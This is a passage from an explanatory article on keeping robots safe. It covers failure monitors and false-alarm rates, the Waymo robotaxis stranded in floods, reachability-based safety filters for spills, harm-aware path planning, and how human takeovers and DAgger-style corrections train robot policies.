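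| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Disagreement between consecutive plans, as in Sentinel | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| Unusualness, as in FAIL-Detect | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| Internal signals, with the simpler version of SAFE | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The comparison isn't entirely even. The plan-comparison method originally used 256 sampled actions, but here it used ten. It also didn't work with every policy, so some of the averages cover fewer tests. SAFE also had to adapt FAIL-Detect's score and trained it on failures, which the original doesn't need.

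A monitor can fail in unfamiliar situations, just as the robot can. In one simulator, a measure of unusualness scored 88.4% on familiar tasks but 52.8% on new ones, which is close to chance.

Unusualness is also an imperfect sign of failure. Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on a real robot with a crumpled towel and a stray spatula, both absent from the training data. The robot usually failed, but it could still succeed. In another test, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. A detector that raised an alarm at every new towel would soon be a nuisance. Conversely, a misleading combination of ordinary things may not score as unusual at all. SAFE learns from failures, which lets it avoid treating everything new as a problem, but someone has to collect those failures. For its real-robot test, the team recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs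 of each of 13 tasks.

These figures don't show how much warning people get, because they use the highest score from the whole run. The SAFE team also marked by hand when each failure began. They report that SAFE can detect failures early in a run, potentially before they happen. But in two of their real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm after a slip would be too late to prevent a spill if the object were an open bag of rice. Checking predicted outcomes before the arm moves, as Yuan and colleagues' system does, could give a person more time if the predictions are right.

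### Two real failures in thirteen alarms

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and its monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of good runs. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 runs fail, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 9,900 runs go well, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 495 of them.

The share of alarms that are right is

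90 / (90 + 495) = 0.154

or about 15%. A person who answers 13 alarms will find a real failure in two of them, on average.

The result depends heavily on how often the robot fails. With the same monitor:

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

A laboratory test with equal numbers of good and failed runs, like SAFE's on the real robot, would therefore make this monitor look far more trustworthy than an owner would find it. As the robot fails less often, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms will be right, even though the monitor is no worse.

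If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the supervisor will spend 19.5 hours checking alarms over the 10,000 runs, including 16.5 hours on runs where nothing was wrong. If she ignores half of the alarms at random, she and the monitor will catch only 45 of the 100 failures.

Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the monitor would miss more failures. For half the alarms to be right without losing any detections, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. The robot could also respond to an alarm by itself, for example by pausing for a second look. A 5% false-alarm rate might then be acceptable for a kitchen robot, since pausing needlessly with an empty gripper does little harm. The same rate might be too high for a car, because stopping needlessly in traffic is more dangerous.

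### Stopped in the water

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo driverless taxis got stuck. One blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another stood disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A third idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). Waymo suspended the service around 11 a.m.

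The mayor counted at least five stranded cars. A passenger in one of them told the San Francisco Chronicle that remote operators got the car into the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

These cars needed a fallback, which is what a robot does when it cannot continue. Stopping may be a good fallback on an empty street, but in a flooded junction it leaves the passenger surrounded by water and forces other drivers to go round. A stopped car can also block an ambulance.

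Driving on can be worse than stopping. In April, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane and a creek swept it away. The company then recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might keep driving after detecting water that could be impassable, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The software could recognise the hazard but didn't reliably respond correctly. The news reports don't establish why each car stopped in November, so they don't show whether the stops were a side effect of the fix.

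Pulling over is often better than stopping in the lane, but the car has to find somewhere safe. During a storm in Atlanta in May, a Waymo taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, according to its passenger, a video journalist, in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A customer service agent had to reverse it out, and the car later drove into water twice more.

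### A hundred calls for help at once

The base-rate example assumes that failures are independent, but a storm or a crowd can cause many robots to fail at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. Another car drove over a lit firework while carrying passengers, but nobody was injured.

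Many people nearby reported losing phone service. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the broadcaster that a car without communications can't get help. He also said that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. If there were 30 assistants and each car took half an hour, as the one in the November flood did, the last ten cars would wait 90 minutes before anyone started on them.

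Robotaxis had already blocked streets in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025. Another company, Baidu, had at least 100 driverless taxis stop in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). If every robot in a fleet has the same fallback, an event that triggers it in one is likely to trigger it in many, and the stopped robots then add to the emergency.

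### Checking whether a stop is safe

A humanoid can fall when it loses power, so engineers have tried bringing it to a neutral standing pose before switching it off. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that this can also go wrong if the robot is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people.

The September 2026 article describes PRISM, a monitor that the institute developed with the German company Siemens. PRISM estimates whether the robot could still stop safely from its current position, rather than whether it is about to fail at its task, and alerts a human operator if the robot might not be able to stop safely. The researchers built it by simulating many situations, including rare ones too risky to try on a real robot. If a humanoid approaches a conveyor belt with a worker beside it, for example, the operator could move the robot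 somewhere less risky while it still has its balance. Siemens has demonstrated PRISM on a real humanoid just over four feet tall, but the article gives no rates for missed dangers or false alarms.

People can also keep robots out of situations that offer no safe place to stop. When forecasters predicted more storms for San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the weather, according to L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This depends on advance warning, which is available for events with a known date, such as the Fourth of July. In Atlanta, however, the streets flooded before the weather service had issued a flash-flood advisory.

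## Can a robot be stopped before a spill or breakage becomes unavoidable?

Harm can become unavoidable before anything looks wrong. If a robot yanks an open bag of rice upwards by its closed end, a spill may be unavoidable while all the rice is still inside. Engineers use the term "failure set" for the states in which harm has occurred. The larger "unsafe set" also contains the states from which the robot can no longer avoid the harm. To prevent a spill, the robot has to act before it enters the unsafe set.

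### A cup near the edge of a table

Suppose a cup slides along a table divided into cells 1 to 5, with the edge just after cell 5. The cup's speed is the number of cells it moves per step. At each step, the robot can either let the cup slide or brake it, which reduces its speed by one before it moves.

At cell 5 with speed 2, the cup is still on the table, but the robot can no longer keep it from falling. If the robot brakes, the speed drops to 1 and the cup moves one cell, over the edge. If the robot doesn't brake, the cup goes over faster. At cell 5 with speed 1, braking would stop the cup in time.

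Engineers can calculate the unsafe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory. Its central equation is

*V*(*s*) = min{*l*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

Here *s* is the current state (the cup's cell and speed), *a* is an action, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows. The margin *l*(*s*) is negative when harm has occurred. For the cup, the margin can be 5 minus the cell number, with the numbering continued past the edge, so it is 0 at cell 5 and −1 at cell 6.

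The value *V* of a state is the lower of its current margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. *V* is therefore the lowest margin the cup will ever have if the robot takes the best available actions from now on. If *V* is negative, the state is in the unsafe set.

At cell 5 with speed 2, the margin is 0. Braking leads to a state with a value of −1 and sliding on leads to one with a value of −3, so

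*V* = min{0, max(−1, −3)} = −1

The same calculation gives *V* for the other states:

| Speed | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A safety filter uses these values to check each action before the robot carries it out. It predicts the next state and allows the action if *V* in that state is zero or higher. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that keeps *V* highest. If a monitor only raises an alarm, someone else has to find a safe action.

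Suppose the cup is at cell 3 with speed 2, and the robot's policy proposes to let it slide. The cup would reach cell 5 at speed 2, where *V* is −1, so the filter brakes and the cup moves to cell 4 at speed 1. The policy proposes sliding again. This time the filter allows it, because *V* is 0 at cell 5 with speed 1. At the next step the filter brakes and the cup stops at the edge. Real filters usually intervene a little earlier, to allow for delays and errors in the calculation.

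### Learning about spills from pictures

An engineer can write down the margin and the motion of the cup. Nobody has a usable formula for sweets sliding around in a soft bag, and a camera can't see them until they fall out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced both formulas with models learned from data. For a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, they proceeded as follows:

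1. They recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were lifts without a spill and 150 were lifts with one.
2. They trained a world model on the recordings. It predicts compressed versions of the camera images instead of full pictures.
3. A person marked the frame in each recording where a spill first became visible. From these labels, a classifier learned to recognise the failure set, which supplied the margin.
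4. The robot rehearsed inside the world model's predictions. By trial and error it learned an approximate *V* and a fallback policy that keeps *V* as high as possible.

The rehearsal doesn't spill any real sweets, and nobody has to demonstrate how to rescue a tilting bag. But the resulting *V* is only an approximation, because there are far too many possible images to fill in a table like the one for the cup.

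The team first tested a simulated car, for which they could calculate the exact answer, to see how much the approximation loses. The fallback policy kept the car clear of an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable. A policy trained with the car's true position did so from 246.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. Without the filter, the arm's policy knocked over at least one in 18 of 50 runs (36%), although its training had penalised this. With the filter, it did so in 10 of 50 (20%), and safe lifts rose from 64% to 80%. With so few failures, the size of the improvement is uncertain. In one 28-step failure, the classifier detected harm only at the last step, when the blocks had fallen, but *V* was already negative at step 14, when they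 began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that estimated each action's risk of toppling a block and replaced the action if the risk was above a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, the arm still toppled blocks in 28% of runs. Lowering the limit to 0.05 cut this to 22%, but left 70% of runs unfinished.

### A filter that overrides a person

For the real bag, the team deliberately trained a weak policy. It copied 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. When the bag was open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85% of the bag. With the filter it spilled in 4 runs, three of which lost a single sweet. (The paper gives the rates as 73.4% and 26.4%.)

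A stronger policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The filter reduced spills by the weaker policy without obstructing the stronger one. It worked with both policies without retraining, which is one argument for keeping a safeguard separate from the robot's main model.

The same filter also worked when a person teleoperated the robot and could move the bag freely. When the person pulled the closed end up sharply, the filter replaced the movement and the sweets stayed in the bag. It only slowed the motion when the person swung the bag from side to side, and it did nothing when they lifted the bag by its open end. These were demonstrations, so they provide no success rate.

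The filter checked the person's commands 15 times a second and could override them, which is a problem if the person knows about something the filter wasn't trained to detect. Suppose a tea towel catches fire next to the bag and a supervisor tries to use the arm to snatch the bag away. A filter trained only on spills might slow the arm down, because nobody labelled fire as a failure.

### If the prediction is wrong

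A filter can prevent only the outcomes its world model can predict. When Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause a spill, their filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but didn't prevent it. The team suspects that the image software recognised the bags as similar, but the world model had learned how only one kind moves.

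Missing data can make a filter too cautious. In the car simulation, a world model trained without any right turns led the filter to treat states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. Missing data can also make a filter too optimistic, which is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on drives that never entered one forbidden area. When the model had to predict a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car enter the forbidden area.

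Their own filter, UNISafe, treats a very uncertain prediction as a failure. Several small networks predict the next state, and the software measures how much they disagree. If *u* is the disagreement, *u*<sub>max</sub> is the limit and *k* is a scaling factor, the new margin is

min{*l*(*s*), *k* × (*u*<sub>max</sub> − *u*)}

When *u* exceeds the limit, the margin is negative even if the predicted scene looks harmless, so the robot learns to avoid unfamiliar situations just as it avoids spills. As in FAIL-Detect, conformal prediction sets the limit so that familiar movements seldom exceed it, though predictions about those movements can still be wrong.

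The team tested UNISafe in simulation from 1,000 starting positions. A robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished runs | Average share of filtered actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
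| UNISafe, with random variation counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it intervened about five times as often as the plain filter, and one run in five still failed. Some outcomes vary however much data the model has, and a filter that treats this variation as a lack of knowledge stops the robot too often, as the last row shows. On a real arm, the team replayed 50 movements that had knocked over a Jenga tower, and UNISafe again prevented more collapses than the plain filter.

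Several networks can also make the same wrong prediction, because they learned from the same data. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, UNISafe didn't react in time, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot's sensors show a moment later. The recent errors determine a distance *r*, and the filter uses the lowest *V* among all states within *r* of the predicted state. Suppose the world model predicts that the cup will reach cell 4 at speed 2, where *V* is 0. If its recent predictions were off by one cell, the cup might reach cell 5, where *V* is −1, so the filter brakes.

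One safety filter was tested on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded movements. When the camera images arrived ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) late, it rescued twice as many of the runs that would otherwise have failed as the best of the other filters did. When the recorded movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also rescued many runs, while the plain filter prevented few failures.

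Replays can't reveal whether UNISafe makes an arm stall, because an arm that follows a recording can't get stuck. In a simulated task where the arm had to avoid toppling a vase, Cao and Bansal found that UNISafe had the fewest failures under disturbed conditions but often stalled. Their own filter finished more tasks, but it reacts to errors that have already occurred, so it may be too late if the first large error tips the bag.

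### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter that blocked every movement would prevent all spills but make the robot useless. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured such overcaution in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal and a block stood in a different place in each run. The team built three filters and set each to let through about 2% of hazardous actions.

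| What the filter's input comes from | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block let through | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate network reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, largely because they often stopped the ball altogether.

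The first two filters did badly because their compressed images had lost most of the information about the block. The world model was trained to predict, and it could do that well enough without that information. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter never distinguished the two, while the separate network did in 86% of pairs.

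Mootz and colleagues measure this loss of information by grouping similar situations and actions:

overlap = safe actions in groups that also contain a hazard / all safe actions

Suppose a robot has lifted bags safely 100 times. Its compressed images don't show whether a bag is open, so 40 of those lifts fall into the same group as two spills. The overlap, meaning the share of safe lifts grouped with spills, is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per group must block all 40 safe lifts to prevent the two spills. In the maze, the overlap was at least 94% for the first two filters and 44% to 46% for the separate network. Trained filters can distinguish cases within a group, so they don't have to block that many safe actions.

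The results come from one maze and one world model, but they show that a filter with a low average miss rate can still miss many hazards of one kind. The first filter met its 2% target overall but missed 15% of the hazards that involved the block. A household filter could likewise meet its target while missing most of the rare hazards, if it handled the common ones well.

### What people have to decide

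People first have to decide what counts as harm. The lead researcher took about two and a half hours to label the sweet-bag recordings, a job that needs no engineering knowledge because it only involves spotting the frame where a spill appears. But the labels were yes or no, so spilling one sweet counted as much as emptying the bag. The filter also learns only about failures that people label and the sensors can register. If a robot clears heart tablets off a counter, the camera images may look the same as those of a successful cleanup.

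An owner may also want to add a rule after the filter is trained. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid. During training, the software treats images from the world model's data as possible failures, so it learns a *V* that depends on both the current scene and the forbidden one. When the robot is operating, the filter intervenes if the robot is about to make the current scene too similar to the forbidden one.

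The team tested this with an arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. A picture of chocolates in one area made that area off limits, and a different picture moved the restriction elsewhere. The filter also worked for an area between two of the areas used to train ordinary filters. None of the ordinary filters recognised this in-between area as forbidden.

Two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to the rule, so Agrawal and colleagues trained an extra network on labelled examples to measure similarity. In a car simulation, AnySafe's filter wrongly classified 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it. AnySafe can adapt only to the kinds of images in its world model's training data. If that data contained only chocolates on a table, an owner who photographs red wine on a new carpet may get no protection.

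Somebody also has to choose how cautious the filter should be. In AnySafe, a stricter setting keeps objects farther from the forbidden area, and the user can change it without retraining the filter. In the maze experiment, extra caution meant blocking more safe actions. The separate-network filter blocked 7% of safe actions when allowed to miss 10% of hazards, 16% when allowed to miss 2%, and 28% when allowed to miss 0.2%. An owner might accept the loosest setting for a bag of rice but want the strictest for a pan of boiling water.

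### Limiting the damage

A filter can't steer a robot out of danger if the gripper suddenly loses power. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how a robot should move if it might fail at any moment. For example, it could carry a bottle of hot water on the side away from a person, so that the bottle is less likely to scald anyone if dropped. Keeping the robot far from everything would also reduce harm, but it would leave the robot little room to work in a home.

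Their method scores each possible path:

total cost = cost of moving + *w* × expected harm

Expected harm is the probability that a failure at a given point on the path would affect a particular object or person, multiplied by the severity of that harm and added up along the path. The weight *w* determines how much harm matters compared with efficient movement. People choose *w*, and in this experiment they also set the severities by hand, with 10 for the most vulnerable objects and 2 for ordinary ones.

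The team simulated an arm carrying an object across a table along four paths, with *w* = 1. They ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance that the arm would drop the object.

| Path | Cost of moving | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

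The method correctly identified path 4 as the least harmful. But a planner that minimised total cost would choose path 2, which caused 14 times as much harm as path 3 and had a total cost only 0.012 lower. Each path had only about 15 drops, so the observed figures are rough, but the predicted harm for path 2 was still far too low. The software estimates the probability of harm from how much the carried object overlaps, seen from above, with the things below it. It doesn't model how a dropped object bounces or rolls.

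If a person raised *w* to 1.25, the planner would switch to path 3. This would work here because path 3 also had slightly lower predicted harm. But a higher weight can't correct a prediction that ranks two paths in the wrong order. The method predicted less harm for path 1 than for path 3, for example, although path 1 caused about eight times as much. An owner can avoid relying on such predictions by moving the wine glasses off the table before the robot starts.

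## How do people take over from a robot, and what does it learn from them?

Moving the wine glasses only helps if somebody does it before the robot starts. Once the robot is working, a person may have to take over. They can do this in several ways, which place very different demands on the person and on the connection to the robot.

| Form of takeover | What the person has to do | What the connection has to carry |
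|---|---|---|
| Stopping the robot | Notice the trouble and press a button in time | One signal, without delay |
| Nudging it | Stand within reach and push the arm | Nothing |
| Answering its question remotely | Understand the question and know the answer | A question, perhaps a picture, and a short reply |
| Driving it by teleoperation | Steer every movement with suitable controls | Live video one way and commands the other, with little delay |

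*Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), lists three kinds of stop from a machinery standard. The robot can cut power to its motors at once, brake under control and then cut the power, or brake and keep the power on. Cutting the power may make a robot drop what it is holding, so a robot holding a hot pan should probably keep the power on.

A robot can wait for a person to answer its question as long as it is safe standing still. Teleoperation is harder, partly because the switch to human control can go wrong. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoids, cites earlier work in which a mismatch at takeover made a robot's hand jump. *ROVE* also treats human takeovers of humanoids as uneven in quality, because the robots are so complex to control.

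The person may also step in late. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that many policies plan several movements ahead, so an operator may see that a movement is wrong only after the robot has carried out part of it. Gao and colleagues add that if a handover takes longer than the robot can stay safe, the robot needs a safe way to wait. For example, if the rice will spill in two seconds and the operator needs three to connect, the robot has to lower the bag by itself.

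### Why good demonstrations are not enough

A takeover can also teach the robot how to recover from a mistake, since a policy trained only on good demonstrations has hardly any examples of this. For example, if the people who trained the robot always carried a mug upright, its training didn't cover a tilted mug. Once it tilts the mug slightly, it is more likely to choose a bad movement and tilt the mug further.

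Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how such errors accumulate. Let *T* be the number of steps in a task and *ε* the policy's error rate per step in situations from the expert's demonstrations. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. For plain imitation, the cost beyond the expert's own is at most

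*T*² × *ε* = 100² × 0.01 = 100

for a 1% error rate over 100 steps. A cost of 100 means that every step went as badly as possible, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure.

To see why length matters so much, suppose that the first mistake ruins that step and every later one. The expected number of ruined steps is

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) ≈ 37

Over 200 steps it is about 114, so a task twice as long has three times as many ruined steps.

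Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and repeat.

The policy then learns what to do with a tilted mug, because its own mistakes have put tilted mugs into the data. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

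*u* × *T* × *ε* = *u* × 100 × 0.01 = *u*

plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything afterwards. If the expert can straighten the mug in two steps, *u* is about 2. If a wrong action ruins the rest of the task, as a spill might, *u* can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation.

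The two results also measure the 1% error rate in different situations. For plain imitation, it is the error rate in situations the expert encountered, whereas DAgger's bound requires a policy with a low error rate in the situations the robots reached during training, which may be harder to achieve.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap can be smaller than these bounds suggest. They train the policy using a score based on the probability it gives to the expert's action. How far plain imitation falls short of the expert then also grows only in proportion to task length, and methods like DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. Both results hold when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy uses the same rule at every step, and the policy can represent what the expert does.

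People who steer robots often break the first condition, for instance by picking up the same cup in different ways. Foster and colleagues themselves expect corrections to help in practice in ways that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

### Does the person or the robot decide?

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where crashing does no damage. On a real robot, an expert who only noted the right movement would have to let the robot make its mistakes, such as spilling rice. Later methods therefore let the expert take control, which raises the question of who decides when that happens.

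In HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and takes over when she thinks it necessary. This requires constant attention. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot ask instead. It asks in two cases:

- **The situation is new.** The sign of this is disagreement among several trained versions of the policy.
- **The robot is likely to fail.** Another network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal. A low estimate can trigger a request even in a familiar situation, such as threading a ring over a peg.

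The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask for help, for example at 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold so that about 1% of past situations exceed it. The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to what the person is doing and its estimated risk is low. The thresholds for taking control back are stricter than those for asking for help, which prevents control from passing back and forth.

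Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated arm that had to put a ring over a peg. SafeDAgger, an older method, hands control to a person when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's.

| Method | Who decides | Handovers per run in training | Human actions per run in training | Success alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Nobody | None | None | 24% |
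| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but the person steered for about twice as many steps per run as with HG-DAgger. Some of its advantage may come from the extra human data rather than better timing.

Which method is less work depends on how disruptive each handover is. If switching takes the person *L* steps, the burden per run is the number of handovers times *L*, plus the human actions:

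SafeDAgger: 3.89 × *L* + 19.8

ThriftyDAgger: 0.88 × *L* + 43.6

ThriftyDAgger is less work if *L* is more than about 8 steps. Someone coming in from the garden would easily take longer than that, but an operator already holding the controls might not.

The team also taught a real surgical robot to lay a cable around four pegs. After training with plain imitation, the robot failed all 15 attempts. It succeeded in 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger, and in 12 of 15 with ThriftyDAgger. When people could still step in, it succeeded in all 15 with either method. The difference between 10 and 12 is far too small to rank the methods. Gao and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 trials per policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

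### Failing the task and doing harm

ThriftyDAgger uses "risk" to mean the chance of not reaching the goal. Gao and colleagues note that this estimate concerns task success and not physical harm, so human takeover has to complement physical safety mechanisms and can't replace them.

If the kitchen robot's goal is a clear counter, sweeping the heart tablets into the bin brings it closer to success, so the estimated risk stays low. If it can't open a stiff drawer, the estimated risk is high, although nothing bad will happen. A supervisor who relies on these requests will be alerted to the drawer but not the tablets.

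If the tablets look unfamiliar, novelty could prompt the robot to ask for help, but familiar things can be dangerous too. To ask at the right time, the robot would need a separate estimate of harm, such as the value *V* that a safety filter computes for spills.

### What robots learn from takeovers

A recording of a takeover shows both how the person moved and when she lost confidence in the robot. Sirius, the system described in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), uses this timing in training. The operator took about two seconds to react, so the robot's last 15 or so actions before a takeover were probably part of the mistake. Sirius leaves those actions out of training and gives the takeovers half of the total weight, although they make up a small share of the data.

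Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on a real robot arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. An operator watched throughout and stepped in with a 3D mouse, and the policy learned from the recordings over three rounds. Running without the operator, the final policies improved on the success of earlier methods by 27%. With the operator's help, the robot completed every task. The share of human control fell from round to round, and by the third round of gear insertion the robot mostly ran by itself.

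The share of human control may fall because the robot has improved or because the operator has become more willing to let it take chances. Only one operator worked on each task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this person's skill and tolerance of risk could have biased the results.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, point out that stepping in to correct a robot disrupts its work, that even experts do it unevenly, and that it can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. At Physical Intelligence, they therefore combined corrections with the robot's own attempts, which people mark as successes or failures. A network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until success, and the software uses its predictions to label each action as better or worse than a threshold. The software automatically labels human corrections "better", on the assumption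 that experts correct well. The policy trains on both better and worse actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is at work, the policy always receives the "better" label.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The model made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

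Newer methods try to get more out of each correction. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* pairs the movement the policy had planned when the person took over with what the person did from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer the person's version. *BEE* (2026) has a model learn how people would correct each proposed action and how consistently. The robot has to stay close to people's corrections where they are always the same, but can look for something better where they vary. For example, if people always moved a plug to the same sideways position but approached it from different heights, the robot would keep to that position and experiment with the height. With the same amount of new data, BEE averaged 91.2% success, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on all three of its real-robot tasks.

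### Hours of work, and harm

These studies measure human work differently, so it is hard to say how many hours a given improvement takes. In Sirius, each round lasted until the takeovers amounted to a third of the original demonstrations, so three rounds about doubled the human data. In *ALOE* (2026), one round of a task with a phone lasted until the team had, for example, 50 successful runs. A person monitored the robot and, after a failure, reset the scene and demonstrated the correction.

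Short training times can leave out much of the human work. Gao and colleagues describe Real-Time EXPO-FT, a method that raised the number of successes on four fast-moving real tasks from 50 to 116 out of 120 trials. It collected new data for at most ten minutes, but that excludes the earlier demonstrations and the setup, and people still had to reset the scene. HIL-SERL, an influential method, combines trial and error on a real robot with live human corrections. *HIL-UMI* (2026) argues that such methods are hard to extend to many users and places, because each correction needs a physical robot and an operator.

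Harm is largely missing from the results. Liu and colleagues measured success and the share of human control, and Hoque and colleagues measured success, interventions and workload. Amin and colleagues come closer to measuring harm, since an espresso attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the metal filter holder. But an attempt also fails if it takes longer than 200 seconds, and the training score penalises both failures equally. The success rate therefore doesn't show whether the robot spills less or just works faster.

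In *ALOE*, the operator takes over when the robot is about to drop or damage the phone. A team that recorded the reason for every takeover could count near misses as well as measure workload. It would still need many runs to show that failures are rare. According to Gao and colleagues, 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%. By the same reasoning, a team would need about 300 runs without a spill to show that the robot spills in fewer than 1% of runs.

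### Sharing one supervisor among several robots

If a robot needs help only now and then, one person can look after several. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at the ring-and-peg task. In trials where the robots decided when to ask for help, the participants played a card-matching game between requests, as a stand-in for other work. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play the game.

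| Method | Handovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer takeovers, so control switches between the person and the robot less often. ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, and with it the robots completed more tasks than when people watched them continuously.

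Even so, the participants spent about half of each session steering, with 179.4 human actions in 350 steps. Each robot needed a person for about 17% of the time, so one supervisor could serve at most five such robots. Because several robots can need help at the same time, queues would form with well under five.

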